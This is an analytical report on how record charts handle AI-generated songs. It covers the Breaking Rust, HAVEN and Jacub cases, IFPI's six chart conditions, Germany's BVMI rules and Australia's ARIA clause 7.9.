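A song near the top of a sales chart outsold most others that week, but that may take very few buyers. Digital Trends put the number needed to enter such a chart at about a thousand. ChildPets Galore, another AI act, reached number 14 on Billboard's Christian sales chart with 1,000 downloads, according to VICE.

Human acts also benefit from how few sales it takes to chart. In January 2024, Tim McGraw's 20-year-old ballad "Live Like You Were Dying" returned to the country sales chart at number three, helped by a 69-cent price on iTunes. It sold 3,000 copies, up 1,547% from about 180 the week before, so its chart position showed only that a discount had drawn a few thousand buyers.

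Sales charts can also hide which songs are about to become popular. In its second week at number one, "Walk My Walk" kept Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" in second place. Langley's song became the biggest hit of 2026, according to the Associated Press's *How Ella Langley's 'Choosin' Texas' became the longest-running No. 1 hit* (2026).

Still, Breaking Rust had nearly 2 million monthly Spotify listeners in the week the song first reached number one, according to Taste of Country. Some fans asked the singer to tour, apparently unaware that he wasn't real, while one wrote that they liked the song "no matter who created it", according to Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now*. After the news spread, the song reached number two on Spotify's Viral 50 in the United States, but these later streaming figures are harder to interpret because the headlines attracted curious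 listeners.

Another AI act, Xania Monet, is better evidence of demand. The songwriter Telisha Jones created Monet, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to make the music. Monet reached number three on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs and had enough radio play to enter its Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30. Her catalogue had 44.4 million streams in the United States, according to TechRound. A few thousand purchases can't produce those results. Friedman (2026), in *Pop Charts*, promised to take Dalton's songs seriously once he heard one on the radio. Monet's music had been on the radio months earlier.

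### Whether somebody bought the chart places

Several writers suspected the makers or their associates had bought the downloads. Saving Country Music said it was "very likely" that somebody was artificially boosting Breaking Rust and Cain Walker. TIME raised bulk buying as a possibility, Complete Music Update said somebody had "possibly" gamed Dalton's sales, and Friedman wondered whether iTunes was "being conned". None of them produced purchase records or a witness.

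Ordinary demand could explain Breaking Rust's sales. If the act had 2 million listeners and the song sold 2,500 downloads, there was one sale for every 800 listeners.

Dalton's figures look stranger than Breaking Rust's. He had nearly 485,000 monthly Spotify listeners and just under 7,000 sales, or about one sale for every 70 listeners, a far higher rate. But the two numbers come from different dates, one fan may have bought several songs, and bots can inflate listener counts. The download stores could settle the question by counting the different customers and payment cards behind the sales.

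Buying a place on the download sales chart would be cheap. If a song's maker bought 3,000 downloads at $1 each and the store kept 30%, the maker would get $2,100 back, so the place would cost $900. Complete Music Update calls this a marketing expense, because the purchases can't make a profit and, unlike fake streams, don't take royalties from other musicians. But 180,000 extra streams at half a cent each would cover the $900, and "Walk My Walk" had 20 times that many streams by mid-November.

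Human acts have the same incentive. According to Neon Music, they have been gaming this chart for years, and Billboard has changed its rules several times to stop them.

### "I Run" and the takedown notices

HAVEN is a project of two British producers, Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue. On "I Run", released in October 2025, they used Suno to turn Walker's own singing into a soulful female voice. Many listeners thought they were hearing the British R&B singer Jorja Smith. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports that the duo used the hashtag #JorjaSmith in promotional videos and never denied in them that she was the singer. Smith said the voice was not hers.

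Unlike the two download hits, "I Run" was popular on streaming services, reaching number 11 on Spotify's American chart. It entered the main British singles chart at number 56 and was at number seven in the next week's provisional figures, according to The Music's *HAVEN.'s Viral Hit 'I Run' Removed From Streaming Platforms Amid AI Speculation*.

IFPI, the RIAA and Smith's distributor, The Orchard, then sent streaming services takedown notices for "I Run". They alleged that the song infringed copyright and misrepresented another artist, according to Slashdot's *Viral Song Created with Suno's genAI Removed From Streaming Platforms*. Spotify and Apple Music removed the song. The Official Charts Company suspended it from the British chart, citing a policy against music "believed to potentially be infringing", and Billboard withheld it from the Hot 100 because of the notices, as Complex reported.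 In Australia, it still entered ARIA's chart at number eight.

The British and American chart compilers acted on the infringement claims, not on the use of AI. Billboard withheld a song that began with a human vocal, but that same month it kept "Walk My Walk" at number one on its country sales chart, although its vocals were entirely AI-generated.

No court had ruled on "I Run", and HAVEN denied using Smith's voice as a reference. Waiting for a judgment would have let a possible imitation keep its chart place for months. But acting on notices gives the companies and trade bodies that send them considerable power over the charts, and a song excluded during its best week loses that week's chart place even if it later turns out to be lawful.

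On 24 November HAVEN released a new version of "I Run" with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, according to Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*. Smith's label, FAMM, continued to seek royalties. MusicRadar reported that FAMM would share any royalties among Smith's co-writers according to how much of her catalogue each had contributed to.

### How the six conditions would apply

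All three songs came out before the coalition proposed its conditions. The table shows how the conditions would have applied to them, assuming "authorised" means licensed by rightsholders.

| Condition | "Walk My Walk" | "Another Day Old" | "I Run" (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised service | Service unknown | Service unknown | Not met |
| Substantially human made | Not met | Not met | Disputable |
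| No manipulation concerns | Suspicion only | Suspicion only | No known concern |
| Complies with the law | No known lawsuit | No known lawsuit | Disputed |
| Within the service's terms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI use disclosed | Unclear at the time | On social media | Not at first |
| Condition that decides | Human made | Human made | Authorised service |

The human-made condition would have excluded both download hits, because AI sang the lead vocals. Little's claim to have written Dalton's songs would not have changed this, since the industry's definitions concern the recording. A chart compiler would not have needed to find out who bought the downloads. It could also have tried to exclude the songs over manipulation "concerns", but that would have been unfair on the available evidence, since Tim McGraw's sudden jump in sales could have raised the same suspicion.

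Excluding the AI acts would have put Langley at number one on the sales chart of 15 November, but it would not have affected iTunes' own ranking, where Dalton took his 11 places. Exclusion can attract publicity. Saving Country Music notes that Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" became the biggest hit of 2019 after Billboard removed it from the country chart, although the site still supported removing the AI songs.

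For "I Run", the legal condition would have added little, since the compilers already had rules against infringing music. The authorisation condition would have given them a simpler reason to exclude the song, because HAVEN admitted using Suno, which none of the three majors had licensed when the song came out. That reason would have applied even if the voice hadn't resembled anyone famous. Whether the song was substantially human made is harder to decide, because Walker supplied the performance and AI supplied the voice that listeners heard.

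Aragon's version has a human lead vocal, but it might still be kept off the charts. According to The Music, FAMM wants to establish that AI helped write the lyrics and melody. If AI did help, a compiler could decide that HAVEN had also "developed" the new recording with Suno, and exclude it for using an unauthorised service.

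## Sweden's exclusion of a song by "Jacub"

In January 2026, "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), a folk-pop ballad credited to an artist called Jacub, was number one on Spotify's Swedish Top 50. IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the country's official chart, Sverigetopplistan, excluded the song because of its use of AI. Two months earlier, takedown notices had kept "I Run" off the British and American charts.

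### The song's rise on Spotify

The song appeared on Spotify in November 2025, according to Skiddle's *Swedish hit song revealed as AI creation and blocked from charts* (2026). Hiru News' *Song banned for being AI creation* (2026) reported more than 5 million streams on 16 January. Three days later the count was over 6.3 million, and Jacub had more than 935,800 monthly listeners, mostly in Sweden, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*. The song had reached number 14 on Spotify's Norwegian Top 50.

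Some reports said the song had only 200,000 plays in Sweden. That is hard to reconcile with Spotify's listener count, which implies that at least 468,000 people in Sweden had played something by Jacub within a month. The 200,000 may have been a single day's plays.

### How a journalist traced the song

Jacub had no tour dates, media appearances or significant social media profile, according to MyJoyOnline's *Song banned from Swedish charts for being AI creation* (2026). Emanuel Karlsten, a Swedish investigative journalist, looked up the song's registration with STIM, the society that collects royalties for Sweden's songwriters. The registration listed five authors. Four had ties to Stellar Music, a Danish publishing and marketing company: two of its co-founders, an intern, and a Swedish graphic artist who makes illustrations with AI. The fifth, Jacob Berg, had no apparent connection to Stellar,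 but his name had inspired Jacub's.

Karlsten found much the same names behind "Søsken", a song by Ingrid Eikeland, another singer believed to be AI-generated. He concluded that Stellar had used "Søsken" to test the Norwegian market and Jacub to test the Swedish one. If so, the Norwegian test went badly, since "Søsken" had about 102,300 streams by 19 January, roughly a sixtieth of the Jacub song's total, despite coming out a month earlier.

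The registration listed the people who claimed to have written the song but did not show how they had recorded it. Several news reports stressed that two of the registered songwriters worked in Stellar's AI department, but Karlsten wrote that the department handled visuals. Stellar provided better evidence when it acknowledged using AI to generate Jacub's voice and parts of the music, according to Piracy Monitor's *Sweden’s music charts banned an AI-created song*.

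IFPI Sweden excluded the song after Karlsten published his findings. There is no sign that a routine check, like the one Billboard does with Deezer's detector to look for AI acts, had flagged it first.

Karlsten's method worked because the makers had to register the song under their own names to collect songwriting royalties. A similar search for the songwriter credited on Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" found nothing at two American royalty societies. Journalists also have little reason to investigate a song at number 70, so a chart that relies on them will mostly catch AI-generated songs that are big hits.

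### What "mainly" means

Ludvig Werner, who heads IFPI Sweden, said that a "mainly AI-generated" song "does not have the right to be on the top list". A spokesperson said the song did not qualify "under the current rules", which suggests the rule already existed. Neither said when IFPI Sweden adopted it, and no date appears to be public. If IFPI Sweden wrote the rule in January, Stellar could not have taken it into account in November.

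IFPI Sweden does not appear to have explained how it judges "mainly" either. The result for Jacub depends on what the word measures.

| What "mainly" could measure | What is known about the song | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lead vocal | AI generated the voice | Excluded |
| The recorded sound as a whole | AI generated the voice and unspecified parts of the music | Unclear |
| Writing and recording together | People led the writing, by the makers' account | Arguably eligible |
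| Time and effort | The makers describe many late nights of work | Probably eligible |

IFPI Sweden excluded the song, so it presumably either gave most weight to the recording or did not believe what the makers said about the rest.

Some press accounts made the rule sound stricter than it was. Skiddle described it as covering songs made "fully or partly" with AI, and RouteNote's *Sweden disqualifies partly AI-generated folk-pop song from official charts despite Spotify success* gave a similar impression. A ban on partly AI-generated songs would exclude a band's song for having a quiet AI string part, but Werner's wording would not.

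Werner seems to have been less certain than his much-quoted sentence suggests. Hills (2026) reports in *Sweden Bans AI-Generated Hit From Official Music Charts Despite 5 Million Streams* that Werner acknowledged how hard it was to draw and enforce a line, and said the organisation might review its rules.

### The makers' defence

The makers, calling themselves Team Jacub, answered Karlsten in a long email. They said they were experienced songwriters and producers who had put time, money and emotion into the music, not "an anonymous tech company" that had just pressed a button. They described AI as an "assisting instrument" in a process that people controlled. Asked whether Jacub was real, they said it depended on the definition, and that the feelings and stories in the songs came from real people.

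They also tried to distinguish their work from the AI tracks that people upload in bulk. They conceded that generating a song almost nobody plays was fairly easy, but argued that making songs people keep returning to takes something else. They said they had bought no advertising and had found nearly 100 songs by people trying to copy their approach.

This is a reasonable argument that the makers had skill. Choosing what to keep and discard is creative work, and if the imitators had the same tools and failed, the tools alone can't explain the hit. But luck could explain it, and the low numbers for "Søsken" suggest that the team could not produce hits at will. Team Jacub also presented 5 million streams as proof of the song's "long-term artistic value", which a few weeks of listening cannot show. A song's popularity also has no bearing on whether AI mainly generated it.

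The makers denied claims that their prompts had referred to the Swedish singer Albin Lee Meldau, saying that he appeared nowhere in the prompts or reference materials. This suggests that they did write prompts for a music generator, though they could still have written the lyrics and melody themselves.

According to Interspace Music's *IFPI AI Chart Rules Leave Songwriting and Composition Out of Scope*, the song's makers defended the writing and did not argue about the recording. That is mostly right, although they also claimed full creative control over the whole process. They did not say in their published replies that a person had sung the lead vocal.

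Karlsten was less hostile to Stellar than much of the coverage was. He described a publisher that wanted to experiment with new kinds of artists and push the limits of what audiences would tolerate. His description is consistent with the makers having worked hard on the song and told listeners nothing about the voice.

### How the July labels would classify the song

The industry's July definitions would classify the song as AI-Generated because AI generated Jacub's voice, regardless of how much of the song people had written. It would then be ineligible under the coalition's proposal. The definitions support IFPI Sweden's decision and give a clearer reason for it than the word "mainly" does.

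Interspace Music argues that chart compilers must now accept or reject claims of human songwriting case by case, with no label or detector to help. Jacub's song is a poor example of that problem, because a compiler using the July definitions could ignore the songwriting.

Stellar said that it had generated the voice "with the help of AI", which might also describe voice conversion, the technique HAVEN used on "I Run". If a member of the team sang the song and a model then changed the voice, its classification would be unclear under the definitions. A chart compiler could ask for the original vocal take, but none is known to exist.

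MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* suggested a simple remedy of hiring a real person to sing the song. HAVEN had done this with "I Run", and the new version was at number nine on the British singles chart when MusicRadar wrote about Jacub. Under Werner's rule, this might also have worked for Stellar, depending on how much of the backing music was AI-generated.

The song might still fail the coalition's authorisation condition, because the compiler would have to know which AI service produced the backing, and Stellar's published replies refer only to "AI music tools". In September 2025, Sweden's STIM launched a collective licence that lets AI companies train models on copyrighted works in return for royalties. A service with only that licence would have permission from songwriters but not necessarily from record companies, and the coalition did not say whether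 that would be enough.

### A widely streamed song, unlike the download hits

Jacub had at least 468,000 monthly listeners in Sweden, over 4% of the country's population of about 10.6 million and far more than the few thousand buyers who had put Breaking Rust at the top of a sales chart. Subscription streaming accounted for 85% of Swedish music sales in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *IFPI Sverige*, so the song did best in the country's highest-selling format.

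Nobody appears to have produced evidence of fake streams, though bots could have pushed the song to the top of Spotify's ranking. IFPI Sweden did not give manipulation as a reason for excluding it.

Excluding the song therefore made the official chart a less accurate record of listening. Someone who uses Sverigetopplistan to find out what Swedes played in January 2026 will miss one of that month's most popular songs. By contrast, removing "Walk My Walk" from Billboard's country sales chart would have removed a misleading sign of popularity. Billboard allowed AI tracks at the time, saying that its charts reflect listeners' tastes and that AI tracks can qualify through sales, streams and airplay like any others.

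The composer Ed Newton-Rex, quoted by Hills, questioned whether the streams reflected what listeners wanted. He argued that the song would not have climbed so high if Spotify had told people it was AI music, and that it had taken streams and royalties from human musicians. Spotify did not require AI labels then, so many listeners presumably thought Jacub was a person.

However, the song was still number one on 19 January, eight days after Karlsten published the makers' reply. Curiosity may have kept it there, and many Spotify users would not have seen the news. This suggests that a label alone might not have ended the song's run, though it doesn't prove Newton-Rex wrong.

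Piracy Monitor reported that the ban applied to Spotify's rankings, but the song stayed on them and people could still play it. It reached number two on Spotify's global Viral 50, according to Far Out's *Sweden bans viral AI-generated song from charts*. The same month, Bandcamp, an online store popular with independent musicians, went much further and banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" with AI. It said it would also remove tracks it only suspected of breaking this rule, according to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music*. "In substantial part" is a lower threshold than Sverigetopplistan's "mainly", so a song that Sverigetopplistan accepts could be barred from Bandcamp.

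### Since the decision

Stellar is not known to have appealed, and IFPI Sweden has not announced the result of any review. It is also unclear whether the song's makers had anyone independent to appeal to.

Spotify's "AI Personas" policy, which limits recommendations, now covers artists like Jacub. Hannasdotter (2026) reported in *Spotifys AI-artister* that artists could declare AI profiles from 11 August and that listeners would see the labels from mid-September. A similar artist would find it harder to build an audience after declaring an AI profile. An undeclared profile might escape notice if it used a drawing, as Jacub's did, because Spotify mainly looks for photorealistic images when searching for undeclared personas.

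On 30 July IFPI said it was still working to apply the six conditions to charts including Sverigetopplistan. As Werner described it, the Swedish rule covers only how much of a song AI generated, so adopting the conditions would add tests such as authorisation and disclosure.

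## Which charts have adopted the conditions

When IFPI announced the six conditions on 30 July, it had already applied them to the charts it manages, which cover 28 markets, none of them in Europe. It was still working to apply them to 24 national charts that it listed separately, including Sverigetopplistan.

| Status on 30 July 2026 | Region | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Middle East and North Africa | Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, United Arab Emirates |
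| Applied | Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Applied | Southern Africa | South Africa |
| Applied | Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay |
| Planned | Asia-Pacific | Australia, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Planned | Europe | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
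| In neither list | – | Canada, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, among others |

The first group has fewer charts than its number of markets suggests. IFPI names 19 charts across all 28 markets. The 13 markets in the Middle East and North Africa share a family of charts, of which IFPI names only those for North Africa, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

It is also unclear when the conditions took effect there. IFPI wrote in the main text of its announcement that it "will be rolling out" the conditions to these charts, but in the notes that it "has applied" them. It did not give a first chart week.

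IFPI compiles the charts in these 28 markets, including Morocco and Uruguay, so it could apply one definition of "substantially human made" to all of them. In the other 24, each national body may set its own definition.

IFPI's announcement does not name any song removed under the conditions, and it does not commit IFPI to publishing exclusions. Someone would have to compare an official chart with the streaming services' own rankings to notice a missing song, and even then might not learn why it was missing.

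### Germany's rules

Germany was on the planned list, but it published rules the same day. The BVMI, the association of German record companies, commissions the country's official charts from the market research company GfK. The BVMI's rules broadly follow the coalition's but are more specific in several places.

The most useful addition is a definition of "properly authorised and lawful". According to BVMI (2026), the developer must have trained the service only on material covered by a valid licence, a statutory exception or the rightsholders' express consent. A service therefore doesn't need a deal with every major label. Klay would qualify if it trains only on licensed music, as would a model that a musician trained on their own recordings.

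An unlicensed service might qualify too, since EU law lets developers mine works whose owners have not opted out. That would be a broader reading of "authorised" than the usual one, which is "licensed". But the BVMI did not specify which country's exceptions count. A Munich court has already ruled against Suno's older models. If an American court found Suno's training to be fair use, the BVMI would have to decide whether that was enough for a German chart.

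The word "only" also makes the test strict, because one unlicensed recording among millions would disqualify a service. A chart compiler has no practical way to inspect the training data. Universal and Sony, for example, have refused to license Suno v6. Their refusal would not matter in Germany if v6 was trained only on music that Suno had permission to use, but they dispute that it was.

Germany also requires more disclosure than the industry labels do. Artists must explain how AI contributed to the composition, production, voice or sound design, and who was creatively responsible. A band that records a song written by AI needs no industry label, but would have to disclose the AI writing for the song to chart in Germany. It is unclear from the BVMI's announcement whether artists must tell the public or only the chart compiler.

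The German wording on manipulation is fairer to artists than the coalition's. The BVMI requires "well-founded" concerns (*begründete Bedenken*) and says that breaking the rules *can* lead to exclusion, whereas under IFPI's text the affected recordings "must not be included". If a rival bought bot streams for a band's song, the BVMI could leave the song in the chart without breaking its own rule.

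The BVMI's roughly 150 members account for a little over 80% of the German music market. The rules it adopted also apply to non-member companies and to artists who release their own music.

### The other planned charts

Australia announced its rules on 25 August. According to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*, it left the authorisation test out of its chart code for now because licensing between music and AI companies was still developing quickly. IFPI had called the conditions a "unified roadmap", but within a month one national body had defined the authorisation test and Australia's had postponed it.

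The progress of the other 22 charts is harder to establish. Sweden already barred songs that were mainly AI-generated, so it has at least part of the human-made condition. New Zealand would need to change its rules. Aotearoa Music Charts (2025) published revised rules on 30 September 2025, ten months before IFPI's conditions. The revision dealt with matters such as how long older albums can return to the main charts and what counts as a New Zealand artist.

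The French and Irish record companies' associations would presumably decide for their own charts, and the Official Charts Company would carry out their decisions. SNEP (2025), the French association, describes the company as its contractor.

The Korea Music Content Association, a trade body, owns South Korea's Circle Chart and could change its rules by itself. But Kim (2026) reported in *The Hot Topic in the Music Industry in the AI Era* that people in the Korean industry were still calling for standards on the use of AI five weeks after IFPI put the chart on its list. The article quotes Woo Seung-hyun, the association's chairman.

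The association may have reason to be cautious. In August, South Korea's songwriters' society announced criteria for registering works made with AI, then withdrew them on the 25th, citing the views of the National Assembly and recommendations from the culture ministry, according to Kim (2026) in *Korean Music Copyright Association Withdraws Registration Criteria for 'AI-Generated Music'*. The criteria concerned copyright registration, so they don't bind the chart. However, the society and the chart's owner are among six organisations that agreed in March to work together on AI, as Sports Kyunghyang reported in *Korea Music Copyright Association rallies with one voice for the 'AI era'* (2026). A chart rule that defined human work in a similar way could attract the same political attention.

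### The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan

Neither of IFPI's lists includes the charts of the United States, Japan or Britain, which have long been the three largest markets for recorded music, although Music Week, a British trade magazine, reported that music companies had agreed on principles for official charts "around the world".

IFPI did not explain the gaps, but ownership is probably part of the reason. Billboard publishes the main American charts, and Canada's best-known singles chart, the Canadian Hot 100, carries its name. Oricon, a commercial company, and Billboard Japan publish Japan's leading charts. IFPI has affiliated record industry associations in all three countries, but they don't control these charts.

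Billboard had not adopted the conditions by the end of July, and no later decision is known. Its last known policy was to let AI tracks chart like any others. When the coalition published its proposal, Country Aircheck's *AI Chart Guidelines Proposed* reported that there was "no word yet on next steps".

Britain fits the pattern less well, because its record labels own half of the Official Charts Company. The likely obstacle is that the labels need the agreement of the retailers and streaming services that own the other half. Technical difficulty can't be the reason, since the same company compiles the Irish and French charts, which IFPI expects to adopt the conditions. The company can still suspend songs it believes may infringe copyright, as it did with "I Run", but that policy would not cover a fully AI-generated song that copied nobody.

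### Why trade bodies can act faster

A trade body that owns or commissions a chart also represents the companies that want a new rule. Once its board agrees to the rule, the body can have its staff or contractor apply it to the next chart. In Australia, ARIA's rules first applied to a chart published three days after it announced them.

Trade bodies have made other large changes this way. In August 2023 the Korea Music Content Association announced that the Circle Chart would stop counting muted streams, which made up 7% of weekly streams, according to Daum's *Circle Chart to stop adding muted streams to listen count*. Excluding a few AI songs would probably affect far fewer plays.

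Record companies can only ask a commercial publisher like Billboard to adopt the conditions. Billboard has to consider whether readers will trust a chart that leaves out songs people are playing, and whether its data suppliers will accept the change. Outside pressure can also take a long time to work. In its dispute with Billboard, YouTube withheld its data for most of a year and got only part of the change it wanted.

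Record companies have less leverage of that kind because shops and streaming services supply the sales and streaming figures. A label could not pressure Billboard by withholding play counts.

If Billboard adopted the conditions, it could enforce the human-made one sooner than many of the charts on IFPI's lists, because it already has a way to check suspected AI acts. IFPI's announcement mentions no comparable checks for the charts where the conditions already apply.

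Adopting the conditions quickly also leaves less time for consultation. IFPI consulted its member companies, but its announcement does not mention consulting artists, musicians without a label or the public. A publisher that took longer might hear from more of them, though it has no obligation to ask.

Other pressures could lead more charts to adopt the conditions. In *Australischer Musikmarkt reguliert Einsatz von KI in Charts*, Nehrkorn (2026) reports that Oliver Bown, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, observed that people in the industry closely watch what their counterparts in other countries do. Nehrkorn also reports that ARIA's Annabelle Herd urged others, especially radio stations, to introduce similar rules. Billboard's main singles charts in the United States count radio play, so if American stations stopped playing AI-generated songs, those songs would fall on the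 charts even if Billboard didn't change its rules.

### When a song can chart in one country but not another

The differences between charts already affect the kinds of songs described earlier. The table is based on three assumptions: each compiler knows how the song was made, "authorised" on the IFPI-run charts means licensed, and Billboard has kept its earlier policy.

| Song | IFPI-run charts | Germany | Billboard |
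|---|---|---|---|
| Whole track generated by a licensed service | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible |
| Human band with strings from an unlicensed service | Ineligible | Depends on the training data | Eligible |
| Human duo with undisclosed AI drums | Ineligible | May be excluded | Eligible |
| Human band playing a song written by AI | Unclear | Unclear, and must disclose the AI writing | Eligible |

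Australia would probably accept the band with the unlicensed strings, since its code has no authorisation test.

National charts count only what people play and buy in their own country, so excluding a song from the German chart doesn't affect its American total. Its makers can still advertise a Billboard position to a concert promoter in Berlin. Billboard's Global 200 draws on streams and sales from more than 200 territories, and German plays would count towards it even if the song were missing from the German chart.

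The conditions therefore hurt some artists more than others. An American act with undisclosed AI-generated drums loses its place on a few foreign charts but stays on the most famous chart. An act whose listeners are nearly all in Uruguay loses its place on the country's official chart and has no alternative chart.

A record company releasing a song worldwide has a good reason to follow the strictest rules everywhere, because preparing a different recording for each country would be expensive and would split the song's streams. It might ask a producer in Los Angeles for the disclosures that Germany requires, even though Billboard does not require them. The conditions could therefore change how American musicians use AI without any American chart adopting them. Musicians who release their own songs and care only about Billboard would not have this reason to change.

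If Ireland adopts the conditions and Britain does not, the Official Charts Company could leave a song out of the Irish chart and rank it in the British one in the same week, based on the same evidence.

Exclusions could also spread between countries, because a chart compiler might treat a foreign compiler's decision as "reason to believe" that a song fails a condition. This would save work if the first decision was right, but if a detector had wrongly flagged a human singer, several charts could exclude the song within days. IFPI's announcement includes no process for contesting a decision or for a chart to tell the others that it has reversed one, so the singer might have to prove the same facts in each country.

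## Australia's rule and the "Like a Prayer" cover

A dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums was on several ARIA charts when ARIA rewrote its chart code in August 2026. Josh Fawaz, a DJ and producer from Australia's Gold Coast, had released it in April. Annabelle Herd, ARIA's chief executive, refused to name the song at the BIGSOUND conference in Brisbane in September, but said it had been in the charts "through gritted teeth", according to The Music Network.

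### How big a hit the cover was

Radio made the cover famous. It entered RCS Media Monitors' airplay chart at number 30 on 14 May, after the Nova network had played it 98 times in a week (Tuskan, 2026, *Josh Fawaz answers radio’s ‘Prayer’*). It reached number one on a rival airplay chart, the Radio Monitor Hot 100, in June, according to Jenke (2026, *Banning AI From The Charts?*). But Colquhoun (2026, *Madonna rework accused of using AI hits number one*) reported on 10 July that it had topped the national airplay chart that week. McNamara (2026, *ARIA Introduces New Chart Rules for AI-Generated Music*) says it spent four weeks at number one, which could cover both dates.

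On ARIA's charts, its position depended on how much competition it had.

| Chart | What the chart counts | Position of the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Monitor Hot 100 | Radio play | No. 1 in June, no. 3 on 3 August |
| ARIA Singles | Sales and streams of all singles | Peak of no. 67, no. 91 on 3 August |
| ARIA Australian Artist Singles | Sales and streams, Australian acts only | Peak of no. 2, no. 4 on 24 August |
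| ARIA Australian Artist Dance Singles | Sales and streams, dance music by Australian acts | No. 1 on 3 August |
| ARIA Digital Tracks | Downloads | Peak of no. 2 |

The cover spent 16 weeks on ARIA's chart for Australian acts, as the edition for the week of 24 August confirms (ARIA, 2026). Some reports confused this chart with the main one, which also includes overseas acts. Mix's *ARIA Bans AI From Charts* (2026), for example, placed the 16 weeks on ARIA's "top 20 singles chart". By early August, the cover had not risen above number 67 on the main chart.

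The cover had more than 38 million Spotify streams by 21 July (Waworuntu, 2026, *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts*). McNamara gave the same figure on 24 August, so the total was probably higher by then. Spotify's public counts are worldwide, while ARIA counts only Australian plays, which helps explain why the song could stay outside the top 60 despite so many streams.

The cover was more popular with radio stations than with people choosing their own music. Quotas for Australian music may have helped, since a local producer's cover of a Madonna song gives stations an Australian track that listeners already know. Green (2026) reports in *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music* that the cover made up a quarter of daytime "Australian spins" on key stations. Green questioned a ruling by the media regulator, ACMA, that loopholes in the quotas did not need tightening.

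### How the credits changed

Fawaz was slow to explain how he had used AI on the record. Mitch Thomas, a producer who performs as Needs No Sleep, questioned him about it, according to The Music Network. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, also investigated. Jenke (2026) reported in *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash* that by 17 July the song's credits listed AI for the vocals and drums. Fawaz also posted a behind-the-scenes video of himself using Suno. He has defended his use of AI, according to Breaking News English's *Australia bans AI songs from official music charts*.

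The new credits don't seem to have discouraged stations from playing the cover. More than two weeks later, it was still the third most-played song on Australian radio and the most-played by an Australian act.

### What clause 7.9 allows ARIA to do

The new rule is clause 7.9 of ARIA's code, dated 24 August, and first applied to the chart dated 31 August. ARIA will leave a recording off its charts if it "reasonably considers" that the recording's creation, distribution or consumption may break a law or undermine the charts' "reputation, integrity or accuracy". ARIA therefore needs reasonable grounds but not proof.

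The clause lists four kinds of recording that ARIA can exclude:

1. Recordings with manipulated or inflated sales or streams, or with unusual activity that nobody can verify.
2. Recordings that are "not substantially human created", including those in which AI generated all or the primary portion of the creative elements.
3. Recordings that do not comply with industry or legally required AI labelling standards.
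4. Recordings that break applicable laws, including copyright law.

The list applies "without limitation", so these are only examples. This lets ARIA deal with problems it hasn't foreseen, but artists can't know every reason for exclusion in advance. "Reputation" is especially broad, since a song could harm the charts' reputation without breaking any other rule.

ARIA can choose which penalties to apply to a recording it finds ineligible. It can refuse the recording, remove it from future or past charts, adjust its positions, publish a correction, and withdraw certificates and awards.

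Suppliers can face penalties too. The code requires them to be honest, take reasonable care over their information and answer ARIA's questions promptly. If ARIA decides that a supplier has probably broken the code, its chart committee can suspend that supplier's requests to enter recordings. For serious or repeated breaches, it can bar the supplier from the charts. A distributor may supply thousands of artists, so a false declaration about one song could make other artists lose their chart places.

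ARIA relies mainly on those declarations. In its answers to common questions, ARIA (2026) says it now asks every supplier about generative AI on the entry form. If somebody raises a "credible concern", ARIA asks the rightsholder for more information. ARIA doesn't mention using a detector. The system works best when suppliers are honest or, as with Fawaz, a song is popular enough for journalists to investigate.

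### How an artist can dispute a ruling

ARIA promises to tell artists what its concern is and let them respond with evidence before it decides. That promise appears in its published answers but not in the code. If the artist's supplier disagrees with a ruling, the dispute goes through these steps:

1. An ARIA executive from outside the charts department prepares the case for the Chart & Marketing Committee. The file contains both sides' positions and the executive's recommendation.
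2. Committee members have at most 48 hours to decide, usually by answering a yes-or-no question. A majority wins, and members who don't reply count as accepting the recommendation.
3. The ARIA board makes the final decision by majority vote.

Because silence counts as agreement, the executive's recommendation could succeed even if most members never replied. The committee has a 48-hour limit, but the board has no deadline, so a song could pass its peak before the board decides.

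ARIA can remove a song from old charts at any time, but a band it has wrongly left out has only 19 hours to insist on a correction. ARIA publishes its main charts at 5 pm on Friday and has no duty to correct a mistake unless somebody reports it by midday on Saturday, though it may still republish the chart later.

Disputes and their outcomes are confidential unless ARIA authorises disclosure, and ARIA won't publish a list of the recordings it has assessed or excluded. This protects artists from publicity over a false suspicion. But ARIA tells independent artists that any process for removing recordings must be transparent and consistent. Without published decisions, musicians can't check whether ARIA applies its public rules consistently.

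### How the code differs from the six conditions

ARIA presented its rule as following IFPI's principles, but it adopted only some of the conditions and described them differently in each document. The table compares the code, ARIA's 25 August statement and its answers to common questions.

| Coalition's condition | ARIA's code | Public statement | Published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised service | Absent | Absent | Not applied "at this stage" |
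| Substantially human made | Included | Included | Included |
| No manipulation concerns | Included | Included | Included |
| Complies with the law | Included | Mentioned only as a duty on suppliers | Included |
| Within the service's terms | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI use disclosed to listeners | Must meet labelling standards | Absent | Accurate declaration to ARIA |

The public statement gives only two conditions, so an artist who read nothing else might miss the rules on law and labelling. The labelling rule is also unclear. Under the code, ARIA could exclude a song for not complying with the industry's voluntary scheme, but ARIA says in its published answers that an accurate declaration to ARIA itself is what matters for the charts.

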